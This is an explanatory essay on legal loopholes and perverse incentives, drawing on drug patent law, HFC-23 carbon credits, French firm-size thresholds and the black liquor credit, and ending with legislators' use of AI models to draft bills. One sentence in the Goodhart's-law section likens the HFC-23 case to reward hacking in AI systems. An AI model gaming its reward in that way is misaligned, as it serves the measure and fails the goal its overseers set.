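Leo Katz, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, rejects the usual explanation of loopholes, which is that no text matches its purpose exactly. He calls this the mismatch theory. One of his counterexamples, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why What Everybody Thinks About Loopholes Must Be Wrong*, is the observant Jew who may not switch on a light on the Sabbath and hires a gentile to do it, but does not believe that God drafted the commandment badly. Katz also points out that most people would rather mislead than lie outright, although there is no statute whose wording they could exploit.

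His own explanation starts with voting. Suppose a law school wants to fine professors who mark exams late, and the faculty splits into three equal groups.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radicals | €1,000 a day | €100 a day | No fine |
| Moderates | €100 a day | No fine | €1,000 a day |
| Conservatives | No fine | €1,000 a day | €100 a day |

Radicals and moderates would outvote conservatives to pass a €100 fine for lateness. But a professor who is always late first proposes raising it to €1,000. Radicals and conservatives vote for the increase, and then moderates and conservatives reject the €1,000 fine, leaving no fine at all. Without breaking any rule, the professor has defeated a popular proposal by adding an option that most of his colleagues did not want. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, every voting system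 that meets a few modest conditions has some problem of this kind, unless it is a dictatorship.

Katz's next premise is that a decision based on several criteria resembles a vote. Someone choosing a car ranks the models by price, safety and looks, then has to combine the rankings as an election combines voters' rankings. His other premise is that applying a legal doctrine involves this kind of decision. Self-defence, for instance, requires balancing a person's right to stand her ground against the principle that force should be proportionate. Katz concludes that people can manipulate legal doctrines as they manipulate votes, by adding or removing options.

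Katz and Sandroni turn this into mathematics. Let $C(S)$ be the options that are legal when the available options are $S$. For a person under deadly attack who may have a safe way out,

$$C(\{\text{kill, die, escape}\})=\{\text{die, escape}\}, \qquad C(\{\text{kill, die}\})=\{\text{kill, die}\}.$$

Someone who wants to kill an enemy can provoke an attack in a place with no exit, because removing the option of escape makes the killing legal. In other cases, adding an option makes a forbidden act legal. Katz and Sandroni use a theorem of the economist Amartya Sen to show that a legal system resists both manoeuvres only if the legal options are always the highest-ranked ones available in a single ranking of all conceivable options.

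They then argue that no reasonable system works like that. Suppose criminals tell a writer to help rob a bank ($r$) or suffer severe pain ($p$). She may legally help. If they threaten only to destroy her manuscript ($m$), she must refuse. If she had to choose between the pain and losing the manuscript, either choice would be legal because it is her own business. A single ranking would have to place $r$ level with $p$, and $p$ level with $m$, but $m$ above $r$, which is impossible.

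The criminal law scholar Kimberly Ferzan (2012) is unconvinced by the self-defence example. In *Why the Law Is So Perverse*, a review with the same title as Katz's 2011 book, she argues that the duty to retreat expresses one principle, that an innocent defender may kill only when necessary. On her account, a man who arranges to be trapped has killed unnecessarily, so he has followed the rule but defeated its justification, as the mismatch theory holds.

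Levmore, in *Public Choice and Law's Either/Or Inclination*, also objects that a single decision-maker, unlike a group of voters, can give each consideration points and stay consistent, and that the theory predicts little. Katz uses it to explain why law prefers sharp categories, yet American courts and legislatures have largely replaced the rule that a partly careless accident victim recovers nothing with one that reduces her damages in proportion to her fault. Overcoming Bias' *Why Is Law Perverse?* offers an explanation for such oddities that relies less on logic: most people cannot choose which law applies to them, so lawmakers feel little pressure to tidy it up.

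The 2022 proof partly answers Levmore's first objection, because no single score per option can reproduce the duress rule. But a judge could still apply a consistent test, such as excusing the robbery whenever the threatened harm is grave enough. That test counts as "manipulable" in the paper's sense simply because its answer depends on the alternatives. A rule that lets a passer-by smash a car window to rescue a child if nobody has the key is manipulable in the same way. Someone could throw the key away first, but hardly anyone will. The theorem shows that any sensible legal system leaves such openings, but not how many of them matter.

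Katz and Sandroni's account does not replace the standard theory, which attributes loopholes to a mismatch between a rule's wording and its purpose. The example levy has one stipulated purpose, and both landlords avoid the levy through the difference between that purpose and the words "period" and "rent". In *A Theory of Loopholes* (2010), Katz held that most loopholes have nothing to do with rules that cover too much or too little. By 2022, he and Sandroni described their account as a complement to the standard theory, which is an easier position to defend.

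Katz writes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Real Reason for Loopholes* that a lawyer who exploits a loophole need not feel any worse than a parliamentarian who derails a bill with a clever amendment. Huang replies that people object to a particular lawyer winning a particular gain for a particular client, and that the logical necessity of loopholes in general does not address this objection.

### Hatch-Waxman: repeated stays

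American drug law shows how a loophole and its patch work. Before 1984, a generic drug company could not seek approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) until the conflicting patents had expired, so the FDA's review time in effect lengthened the patents. The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 let generic companies apply earlier and rely on the original manufacturer's safety data, and gave brand-name companies extra patent protection in return. Timothy J. Muris, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, described the act as a compromise between cheap generics and continued research (*Testimony of The Honorable Timothy J. Muris*, 2003).

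Under the act, a brand-name company lists the patents on its drug in an FDA register called the Orange Book. A generic company that wants to enter the market before those patents expire must certify that they are invalid or that its product does not infringe them. If the brand-name company sues within 45 days, the FDA cannot approve the generic for 30 months, unless the patents expire or the generic company wins in court sooner. One such stay did little harm, because the FDA took about 25 and a half months on average to approve comparable generics even when nobody sued, according to the FTC's July 2002 study *Generic Drug Entry Prior to Patent Expiration*.

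But the act did not limit a brand-name company to one stay. If the company listed another patent after the generic company had applied, the applicant had to certify again, and a new lawsuit started another 30-month stay.

GlaxoSmithKline did this with its antidepressant Paxil. When Apotex applied to sell a generic version in March 1998, the Orange Book listed one patent on the drug. GlaxoSmithKline sued, and the resulting stay ran until about November 2000. Meanwhile it listed nine more patents and sued Apotex over four of them. The five overlapping stays blocked approval for about 65 months, 35 more than a single stay would have. Paxil's sales were then over $1 billion a year.

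The FTC found that later-listed patents led to extra stays for eight of the 104 drugs it studied, six of them since 1998. The extra stays added four to 40 months of delay. Courts had ruled on the later patents for four of the drugs, and each time found them invalid or not infringed.

Some of this may not meet the fair-reading condition for a loophole. The act did allow repeated stays, but the FTC doubted that many of the later patents belonged in the Orange Book. Some of those on Paxil covered a known substance made by a supposedly new process. The FDA did not check whether patents were properly listed, saying it lacked the expertise, and courts had held that generic companies could not sue under the act to remove a listing. Companies could therefore benefit from a questionable reading of the listing rules that nobody had a practical way to test.

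In June 2003 the FDA limited brand-name companies to one stay per generic application. GlaxoSmithKline soon asked the FDA to remove three Paxil patents from its list, and Apotex began selling its version earlier than expected, according to the FTC. That December, Congress put a limit into the statute. Only patents submitted before the generic application could trigger a stay, and a generic company facing a lawsuit could ask the court to order a listing corrected or deleted. Congress also required companies to file certain settlements with the FTC. This mattered because companies were already delaying generics in another way.

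### Hatch-Waxman: paying for delay

The Hatch-Waxman Act encourages generic drug companies to challenge weak patents. The first company to do so gets 180 days during which the FDA may not approve another challenger's generic. Originally, the 180 days began only when that company started selling its generic or a court ruled against the patent. A brand-name company could therefore pay the first challenger to drop its case and stay off the market. The 180 days then never began, and every later challenger had to wait.

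Such a deal is profitable because a monopoly earns more than competing companies would earn together. According to the FTC's study, Abbott paid Geneva about $4.5 million a month to keep a generic version of its drug Hytrin off the market. Abbott had projected that the generic would take more than $185 million of its sales in six months, or about $31 million a month. Both companies gained at the expense of patients and insurers.

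The FTC brought cases, and similar interim deals stopped for a time. In 2003 Congress also made first challengers forfeit their 180 days in some circumstances if they failed to start selling. But after appeals courts upheld settlements with payments in 2005, such settlements became common again. On average, they kept generics out about 17 months longer than settlements without a payment. A patient who paid $300 a month for the brand instead of $30 for a generic would pay an extra $4,590 over that time.

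The dispute reached the Supreme Court in *FTC v. Actavis* (2013). Solvay, which made the testosterone gel AndroGel, had agreed to pay three generic companies millions of dollars, and they had promised to keep their versions off the market until 2015, more than five years before Solvay's patent expired. Solvay could reasonably argue that the settlement brought competition forward, because its patent, if valid, already allowed it to exclude them until expiry. But the patent might have been invalid, and the large payment suggests that Solvay was worried it was.

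The Court held by five votes to three that such settlements can break competition law even when they end before the patent does, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's summary, *Supreme Court Decides FTC v. Actavis Inc* (2013). However, it refused to presume them illegal. Courts must apply the "rule of reason", weighing each deal's harm to competition against its justifications. Cooley's *The US Supreme Court Allows Antitrust Suits Against Reverse Payment Settlements* notes that the Court left lower courts to work out how. Payment need not be in cash. A brand-name company can promise not to launch its own cheap version during the 180 days, which may be worth a great deal to the first challenger. An appeals court held in 2015 that competition law can apply to such promises too.

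Members of Congress have been proposing a statutory ban since at least 2007. One version, the *Preserve Access to Affordable Generics and Biosimilars Act* (Congress Docket, 2025), would prohibit brand-name companies from compensating generic companies for delay. A committee sent it to the full Senate in April 2025, but Congress has not enacted it. A ban on payments is harder to draft than the 2003 amendment, which limited the number of stays with a fairly simple rule, because companies also settle lawsuits for honest reasons and can disguise a payment as the price of something else.

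### General defences against loopholes

In *Actavis*, the Court applied a general competition statute to deals that Hatch-Waxman did not forbid. Tax law relies on similarly general rules against avoidance, which judges can apply to schemes that no drafter foresaw.

Purposive interpretation is the most widely available remedy. A judge works out what a provision is for, then decides whether, read with that purpose in mind, it covers the facts viewed realistically. In England, owners of empty commercial buildings owe a property tax that is partly meant to bring the buildings back into use. Some owners leased them to shell companies with no assets, which then dissolved or went into liquidation. The tax falls on whoever is entitled to possession, and the owners argued that this was now the shell company. In *Hurstwood Properties v Rossendale* (2021), the UK Supreme Court held that Parliament could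 not have meant the person "entitled to possession" to include a company with no real ability to use that right. Under the same approach, a judge applying the example levy could treat a 30-day lease to a guest with a flight home next Saturday as a one-week let.

The method works only as well as the judge can identify the law's purpose, and the legislature may have had several. It also creates uncertainty for people who are not trying to evade the law. The engineer who takes the flat for 31 days might leave on day 20 because her project ends early. Her landlord could not tell from the text alone whether a court would look at the length of the lease, how long she planned to stay, or how long she stayed.

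Under the economic substance doctrine, American courts test whether a transaction did anything apart from saving tax. They developed the doctrine from cases such as *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), in which a taxpayer had set up a company that existed for only a few days so that she could take a dividend in the form of a lightly taxed reorganisation. Congress put the doctrine into statute in 2010. Where the doctrine applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from its effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than that effect. If the transaction fails either requirement, the taxpayer loses the tax benefit and pays a penalty of 20 per cent of the underpaid tax, or 40 per cent if she did not disclose the transaction.

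The cleaning fee would easily fail an equivalent rule for the levy, because the guest pays $1,000 and gets a clean flat for a week however the invoice labels the charges. But people also do many things for tax reasons that legislatures want to encourage, such as investing in solar panels that would lose money without a tax credit. The doctrine cannot sensibly apply to all of these, and the 2010 statute leaves courts to decide when it is relevant. A taxpayer may therefore know that her transaction would fail the test but not whether the test applies to it.

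A general anti-avoidance rule goes further and lets the authorities cancel a tax advantage even if the arrangement complies with every specific provision. Canada has had one since 1988. It covers transactions that abuse the purpose of the provisions they rely on, and the Canadian Supreme Court held in 2005 that the taxpayer gets the benefit of the doubt if the abuse is unclear. Britain's rule, from 2013, applies to arrangements with a main purpose of gaining a tax advantage, but only if nobody could reasonably regard them as a reasonable course of action. The tax authority must seek an opinion from an independent panel before applying it. The double reasonableness test protects ordinary planning, but it also protects any scheme that a reasonable person might defend. A stricter test would catch more schemes but leave more honest taxpayers unsure whether their arrangements are allowed.

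Katz and Sandroni add that people can also get around anti-evasion rules, often by preparing earlier. Bankruptcy courts can undo transfers that a debtor makes on the eve of bankruptcy, so a well-advised debtor moves his assets long before. If lawmakers extend the period that courts examine, he starts even earlier, and courts have to examine more transfers by people who were not planning for bankruptcy. Katz and Sandroni prove that a law could rule out every such manoeuvre only if each act were always legal or always illegal, regardless of what else the person could have done. Under such a law nobody could plead self-defence, because killing an attacker would have the same legal status whether or not the defender could have walked away.

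## Rules that reward the wrong behaviour

Anti-avoidance rules let a court look behind the paperwork at what people really did. They help less when the paperwork is accurate and the behaviour itself is the problem. Suppose a guest rents a flat for 29 nights at $100 a night. The landlord collects $2,900, owes a $290 levy on lets shorter than 30 days, and keeps $2,610. If she adds a thirtieth night free, she owes no levy and keeps the full $2,900. The guest really does stay for 30 nights, but the flat has not returned to long-term housing, and a tourist occupies it for an extra night.

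A perverse incentive is a reward or penalty in a rule that moves ordinary, honest behaviour away from the rule's purpose. Unlike a loophole, it can affect people who aren't trying to get round the rule. The free night is a borderline case, since a landlord might offer it purely to escape the levy. But another landlord, who has never thought about tax planning, could make the same offer just because she noticed that her 30-night guests are more profitable.

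Two especially common mechanisms are a measurable stand-in for the real goal and a sharp threshold. The levy has both, since it uses the length of a let as a stand-in for lost housing and stops applying at 30 days.

### Goodhart's law and the waste gas HFC-23

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. In the popular version of Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Before there is a rule, the measure and the goal may move together because nobody has a reason to raise the measure without advancing the goal. Once money depends on the measure, people look for the easiest way to raise it, which may do nothing for the goal. Reward hacking in AI systems follows the same pattern.

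Carbon credits for HFC-23 are a well-documented case. Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 produce HFC-23 as a waste gas, and usually release it unless a law or a payment gives them a reason not to. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, a tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A factory that burned the gas could earn one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent it destroyed, and the buyers of those credits could then emit more. The credits were meant to reduce the amount of HFC-23 in the atmosphere, but they rewarded the amount destroyed, which measures that reduction only if the credits don't affect how much gas the factory makes.

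Let $Q$ be the tonnes of refrigerant a factory makes, $w$ its waste rate, and $w_0$ the waste rate it would have had without credits. If it destroys all its HFC-23 and nothing limits its claims, then

$$\text{credits} = 11{,}700\,wQ, \qquad \text{excess credits} = 11{,}700\,(w-w_0)\,Q.$$

A hypothetical factory that makes 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant with 2 per cent waste earns 2.34 million credits for destroying the waste gas. If it lets the waste rise to 3 per cent, it earns another 1.17 million credits, worth €11.7 million at €10 each, for destroying 100 tonnes of gas it would not otherwise have produced. Destruction cost less than €1 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, while credits peaked above €24 in 2008, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*. The credits could be worth more than the refrigerant cost to make.

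*Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) examined three projects at two Russian sites that earned credits for destroying two potent waste gases, HFC-23 and SF6. Two of the projects began with safeguards against producing extra waste gas to earn credits. In June 2011 those two adopted a new way of calculating credits, backdated to January 2010, that dropped the safeguards. Waste of both gases rose abruptly from the second quarter of 2011 to levels the plants had never reported. Most of the rise came from more waste per tonne of product, so higher demand for the products cannot explain it. Kollmuss and colleagues put the excess at 28 to 33 million credits, or 66 to 79 per cent of all credits issued for the periods without safeguards.

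The timing is strong evidence that the credits caused the rise, but in some periods the plants' records showed more HFC-23 burned than generated. The third project, which covered SF6 at a plant in Perm, started only in 2011 or 2012 but claimed credits back to 2008. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports that waste SF6 there was 16.9 per cent of useful output in 2008 to 2010, compared with 2 per cent before the plant could earn credits. Some of the increase may therefore have existed only in the records. If so, that part was misreporting rather than a response to a perverse incentive, although the credits rewarded both.

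Similar evidence comes from the Clean Development Mechanism, a separate Kyoto scheme for developing countries. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for it. The effect on total emissions is less certain. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, argue that critics exaggerate the harm by ignoring other plants that received too few credits for real cuts, which may have offset the excess credits. Even if it did, the plants that received too many credits still had a reason to produce more HFC-23.

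Schneider proposed fixing this with an ambitious benchmark. Such a rule could calculate every plant's credits from a fixed, low waste rate, whatever the plant's actual rate. Extra waste would then earn no credits, and a wasteful plant would only lose refrigerant it could have sold.

### French firms with 49 employees

Economists call a threshold like the levy's a "notch", because the total bill jumps when someone crosses it. A landlord whose spare nights would have stood empty loses very little by giving them away. Even if she could have sold them to another short-stay guest for $90 each after the levy, she gains by adding one free night to a 29-night let or two to a 28-night let, and breaks even by adding three to a 27-night let. Lets of 28 and 29 nights should therefore become rare, and lets of exactly 30 nights common.

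French labour law gave firms a reason to stay below 50 employees. A firm with 50 employees had to set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 per cent of payroll, form a health and safety committee, create a profit-sharing plan and send the government detailed monthly reports on its labour contracts. Collective dismissals also became more expensive. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied tax records from 1995 to 2007 and found a cluster of firms just below the threshold, with a sharp drop in the number of firms between 49 and 50 employees. About 12 per cent of firms with 49 employees stayed the same size for a second year, compared with 4 per cent of those with 47 and 2 per cent of those with 52.

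To estimate what the duties cost, Garicano and colleagues used the fact that firm sizes in most countries follow a power law, a smooth curve on which large firms are rarer than small ones by a predictable proportion. The French curve has a bulge just below 50, a dip that lasts until about 59, and fewer large firms than the curve for small ones predicts. In their model, that shape fits a cost equal to a 2.3 per cent tax on all of a firm's labour once it has 50 employees, less a one-off saving of 0.941 of a worker's annual pay. The saving surprised them, and they suggest that the compulsory record-keeping may help firms to run better. At the fiftieth employee the total is

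$$50 \times 0.023 - 0.941 \approx 0.21,$$

so hiring her costs the firm about a fifth of a year's average pay on top of her own wages.

The cluster is solid evidence that firms respond to the threshold, though it is less clear in a second dataset, so some of it may reflect how firms count their staff. The cost estimates are less certain. The implied tax ranges from 0.7 to 5.9 per cent, depending on the assumed rate at which returns diminish as a firm grows. The estimated loss of 3.4 per cent of GDP falls to 1.3 per cent if wages can adjust freely. The estimates also leave out any value workers place on the councils and committees.

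The legislature deliberately exempted small firms, so a firm that stops at 49 employees isn't using a loophole. But if it would otherwise have grown to 55, six fewer people have jobs there and its 49 employees have no works council.

A gradual change usually works better than a notch. The city could reduce the $290 levy on a 29-night stay by $10 for each extra night, so that it reached zero at 58 nights. A free thirtieth night would then save the landlord $10 instead of $290. The new rule would be more complicated and would tax some lets that the old one exempted. It also wouldn't fix the other fault, which is that the length of a let is a poor guide to whether a resident could have lived in the flat.

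### The black liquor credit

Cooking wood chips to make pulp leaves a sludge called black liquor, which American paper mills have burned for energy since the 1930s. In 2005 Congress created a tax credit of 50 cents for each gallon of "alternative fuel" that a business mixed with an ordinary fuel such as diesel, and in 2007 it changed the definition of fuel made from plant matter. In late 2008 paper companies began adding a little diesel to their black liquor and claiming the credit.

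To qualify for the alternative fuel mixture credit, a mixture needed only 0.1 per cent ordinary fuel, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Prohibition on Alternative Fuel Credit and Alternative Fuel Mixture Credit*. One gallon of diesel in a 1,000-gallon mixture therefore earned a company $499.50. The credit had no upper limit, and the fuel did not have to be used for transport. If the credit exceeded the company's fuel tax, the government paid the difference in cash. The Nation's *Pulp Nonfiction* reported that International Paper received $71.6 million for a single month. Natural Resources Canada's *U.S. tax credits continue to pay out* (2013) put the total for 2009 at $6.5 billion for 21 listed companies, or around $9 billion including private companies.

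There is a good case for calling this a loophole. The mills needed the diesel only to qualify for the credit. Their compliance was hardly in doubt, since the IRS decided in *Black Liquor; Calculating the Claim* (2010) that even the water and inorganic solids in black liquor counted towards the credit. Senator Max Baucus, who chaired the Finance Committee, said that Congress had never intended the credit for this fuel. In *Hearing Statement of Senator Max Baucus Regarding Technology Neutrality in Energy Tax* (2009), he recalled that an earlier credit for synthetic fuels had led companies to spray coal with chemicals solely to collect the credit.

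The case for calling the credit a perverse incentive begins with the mills openly making the mixture Congress had offered to pay for. A credit meant to reduce the use of fossil fuel paid them to add diesel to a process that needed none. It also affected the paper market. The New Zealand Forest Owners Association's *Black liquor subsidy props US pulp output* (2009) reported that the credit was worth $150 to $200 per tonne of pulp and had changed the way many mills ran their plants. Recyclers, who had an interest in the matter, complained in Recycling Today that it discouraged paper recycling.

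Both arguments depend on the payments having defeated the law's purpose, which the industry denied. In a memo published in The Nation's *Paper Industry Panics*, an industry representative argued that the credit supported renewable energy and jobs, as policymakers wanted. The steelworkers' union, USW, said the proposed repeal "makes a mockery of the intent of Congress". Black liquor is a renewable fuel, but the mills were already burning it, so most of the money bought no additional renewable energy.

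On balance, mills exploited a loophole when they added a token amount of diesel, and responded to a perverse incentive when they made extra pulp. Rewording the rule could close the loophole, and the Senate Finance Committee drafted language that excluded fuels derived from making paper or pulp. To remove the perverse incentive, Congress needed to change what the rule paid for. It could have limited the credit to transport, capped it, or paid only for alternative fuel beyond what each business already used. Raising the minimum share of diesel might have made things worse, because mills could have burned more diesel for as long as the credit covered the cost.

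The first credit expired at the end of 2009, but black liquor also fitted the definition of biofuel from inedible plant material, for which there was a second credit of $1.01 a gallon. *Cellulosic Biofuel Claims* (Wilson, 2010), a memo from the tax agency's lawyers, explains that this credit required no diesel and that a mill could claim it for some of its 2009 liquor and the first credit for the rest. The committee's patch would not have affected the second credit. Congress excluded black liquor from it only for fuel sold or used from 2010 onwards. ProPublica reported that the House of Representatives had counted on saving about $25 billion from this exclusion, although paper companies doubted that they could have met the conditions for the credit.

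### Why drafters need a forecast

Anyone who compared two lists of taxable games could have found the Estonian error. Checking the wording would not have revealed the problems with HFC-23 or the French threshold, because they come from facts outside the text, such as the cost of a works council or a chemical plant's ability to vary its waste rate. The phrase "fifty employees" is clear and conflicts with nothing.

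A drafter therefore has to forecast behaviour to find a perverse incentive. She can list the groups a rule affects and what each could do, including things nobody does yet because they aren't profitable. She then works out what each option would earn under the rule and whether the most profitable one serves the rule's purpose. This takes one subtraction for the free thirtieth night, but a national labour law needs an economic model, or perhaps a simulation of how people would respond.

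Forecasts of a tax credit's cost can overlook major claimants. In October 2008 the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Estimated Budget Effects of the Tax Provisions Contained in an Amendment* (2008) estimated that extending and modifying the alternative fuel credits, in practice for the last three months of 2009, would cost $61 million. The forecasters had apparently not considered paper mills claiming the credits, and by the following April The Nation reported that the extension could cost as much as $2 billion.

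A correct forecast can also fail to prevent a problem. The first two Russian projects had safeguards because the designers of the crediting method had foreseen that plants might make extra gas. The projects dropped those safeguards in 2011, when the same problem in developing countries was already in the news.

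## Where AI has been used to draft laws and regulations

People wrote all the rules discussed so far. Since 2023, legislators and officials have also asked language models for legal text, and the harm an error can do depends on the kind of text. Operative text, such as the single sentence of the example levy, becomes law if the legislature passes it. Explanatory notes explain the purpose of each clause, and summaries describe a bill to colleagues or the public. An error in a note or summary doesn't change the wording of the law, but it can mislead the people voting on the bill, and courts in some countries consult explanatory notes when a clause is unclear. Officials also use models to search existing law for rules to repeal or simplify.

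The first well-known cases date from 2023. McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* reports that Ted Lieu, a California congressman, used ChatGPT to write what he called the first piece of federal legislation by an AI. It was a resolution supporting Congress's attention to AI, so it changed no law. In the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre, councillor Ramiro Rosário asked ChatGPT for an ordinance to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. He submitted the answer unchanged and told his colleagues where it came from only after they had passed it and it had taken effect.

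### Bill text in the US House

U.S. House staff now have official access to AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) traces the first AI guidance on Capitol Hill to a private 2024 meeting of about 150 chiefs of staff. By December 2025, according to a House hearing record, 150 members' offices had licences for Microsoft Copilot, and every office could get them from January 2026. But one aide who uses Claude told the Inquirer that he wasn't sure exactly what was permitted.

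In January 2026 the Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative House members, published a plan for $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts, prepared with the help of an AI tool called the "Byrd Bot". Certain budget bills can pass the Senate by a simple majority, but under the Senate's Byrd Rule each provision must affect the budget. The group built the bot to generate legislation that meets this condition, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use 'Byrd Bot' AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026).

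Later in 2026, Politico reported that congressional staff and outside groups were using Claude and ChatGPT to draft bills, and that the House Office of the Legislative Counsel was struggling to check them. Politico interviewed eight current and former officials who have worked with the office, according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*. Four staffers involved in drafting said AI use was becoming routine.

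One unnamed person who had advised the office on AI said the office spends longer fixing AI drafts than it would take to write the bills from scratch. This seems to be an impression, since Politico's report cites no record of anyone's hours. But Warren Burke, who heads the office, had made a similar point to Congress in March, writing that text from outside the office, whether by a person or a computer, often takes significantly longer to review and revise. He added that the office was "bracing for AI to expand our workload". The people Politico interviewed described wrong citations and badly chosen definitions, among other faults.

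A finished text can be slower to work with than an idea, as an older way of writing tax law suggests. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* describes how Ward Hussey, the House's main tax drafter for much of the postwar period, questioned committee staff about their policy choices and the alternatives before he wrote the statutory language. In the mid-1990s, long before chatbots, the House tax committee began to require legislative language at an earlier stage. When a model writes the bill, a drafter has to work backwards from the words to the policy, and may find that nobody chose some of that policy.

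Some bills can skip this questioning. In his 2025 testimony, *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, Burke said that the office had recently set up its first "formatting only" track, which lets clients who already have a text get it put into the proper format without legal review. The track saves the lawyers' time for clients who want their advice, and many bills have little prospect of becoming law when they are introduced. But a staffer could also use the track for a bill written by Claude.

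In June 2026, before Politico's report, a summary of an amendment to the annual defence bill from the office of Florida congresswoman Anna Paulina Luna was released with the words "Claude responded" left in it. Luna first posted that her staff had used AI "to correct a draft text". She then deleted that post and wrote that they had only checked the summary's spelling and grammar (Novak, 2026, *MAGA Congresswoman Denies Using AI to Write Bill*). The leftover words show that somebody pasted in a chatbot's answer without reading it closely, but not who wrote the amendment.

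Luna went too far in also claiming that no legislation is ever drafted with AI, on the grounds that all House bill text comes from the Legislative Counsel, which is not allowed to use AI. Members can bring their own text, and some of the office's staff are testing Copilot for tasks such as legal research. The office already uses the Comparative Print Suite, a language-processing program that shows how a bill would change existing law and returns an error when it can't place a change with confidence. But Charlotte Lee, who helped design that program, told Politico that the office's lawyers, who know the most about drafting, can't use commercial AI, while members and interest groups can.

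Politico found no entirely AI-written bill that either chamber of Congress had voted on. Congress may still have passed a bill with some AI-written clauses, but this would be hard to find out because, according to one staffer, people who use AI for drafting tend not to talk about it.

### Why requests rose by both 72 and 5.7 per cent

Two very different figures for the growth in the Legislative Counsel's work have appeared alongside these reports. Both come from Burke and compare the Congress that began in January 2025 with the previous one. Gizmodo published one of them, a 72 per cent rise in requests, next to staffers' warnings about AI.

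| Period | Previous Congress | Current Congress | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 60 days | 3,271 | 5,623 | +72% |
| First 13 months | 21,979 | 23,239 | +5.7% |
| Remainder, by subtraction | 18,708 | 17,616 | −5.8% |

If both sets of figures count the same kind of request, the last row means that the office received fewer requests after the first 60 days than in the same months of the previous Congress. The 72 per cent rise was an early rush. Members may have hurried because their party had just won the presidency and both chambers. The number of bills introduced in those 60 days also rose, by 39 per cent, so the rush wasn't limited to ideas that members soon dropped.

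If AI drafting had been spreading steadily, it should have pushed requests up later in 2025 as well, but the totals show no such effect. Burke's 2025 testimony, the source of the 72 per cent figure, mentioned AI only as something the office was studying, not as a cause of the increase.

The 5.7 per cent figure doesn't show that AI made little difference, either. A request counts once whether it arrives as a two-line idea or a 200-page draft. If a tenth of 20,000 requests came with AI-written text and each of those took two hours longer to handle, the office would need 4,000 extra hours, about what two lawyers work in a year, even if the number of requests stayed the same. To measure the effect, the office would have to record how each text was written and how long the lawyers spent on it.

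The office is also under pressure for reasons unrelated to AI. In the previous Congress it prepared 30,494 bills, almost three for each one introduced, and 21,484 amendments. It has since hired many attorneys, but by early 2026, 58 per cent of its 78 attorneys had less than ten years' service.

### State legislators without staff

State legislators have been more open about using AI. For *Artificial intelligence crept into lawmaking in 2026, prompting excitement — and concern*, Hult (2026) interviewed several in South Dakota. Scott Odenbach, a Republican representative, has asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, for first drafts of bills, though he couldn't recall which ones. John Hughes, a lawyer who doesn't specialise in property tax, used Grok, with a colleague's help, to fit a bill on a new class of taxable property into the state's tax system. He told a committee that he was "astounded" by the result,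 and the committee rejected the bill the same morning.

That colleague, Kent Roe, runs all his own drafts through Grok. He asks the same question ten times and trusts the answer if nine of the replies are very similar. This catches random errors, but a model that gets South Dakota law wrong may well make the same mistake all ten times.

South Dakota has the smallest state legislative staff in the country, according to John McCullough, who heads its Legislative Research Council. The council's legal experts review every proposal before it becomes a bill, and legislators told Hult that this review and the several votes a bill needs would catch errors. McCullough, who had seen a chatbot invent a statute, was less sure that AI could be trusted to check for conflicts with existing law. The council had no formal policy on AI.

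Vermont's legislators often have no office or paid staff. Monique Priestley, a Democratic representative there, told McQue that she uses models to compare other states' laws and to suggest changes to provisions she uploads. Her research on how states protect the data they hold led her to a California law, and she based a bill on it. She has another person check the work. Her main worry was that a lobbyist could persuade a committee chair to adopt AI-written language directly, and that the text could then pass without any lawyer having reviewed it, though she knew of no case where this had happened.

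### The Transportation Department's plan to use Gemini

The Department of Transportation has the most ambitious announced plan for AI-written regulations in the United States. ProPublica revealed the plan in January 2026, using internal records and interviews with six staff members. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, wanted it to take 30 days to get from an idea for a rule to a complete draft ready for review by the White House's regulatory office. He thought this was possible because Google's Gemini model should be able to write a first draft in no more than 20 minutes.

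More than 100 employees attended a demonstration in December 2025. One of them recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work of writing regulations and staff could do the rest. He asked the audience for a subject and typed some keywords into Gemini, which produced what looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency sets out a planned rule for public comment. One staff member noticed that it seemed to lack the operative rule, the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations.

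By that account, the demonstration produced explanatory text but no legal text. The presenter had also dismissed most of the content of these documents' preambles as "word salad". Some of it probably is, but an agency uses the preamble to give its reasons, and judges look there when they decide whether it acted arbitrarily.

Zerzan argued that the plan would save time, since complex federal rules can take months or years to write. He told colleagues that the department didn't need a perfect rule, or even a very good one: "We want good enough." A reasonable argument for this is that an outdated rule stays in force while officials polish its replacement, and the public can point out faults in a proposal before it becomes final. But commenters may not notice a rule's worst problem, which may lie in how companies will respond to it.

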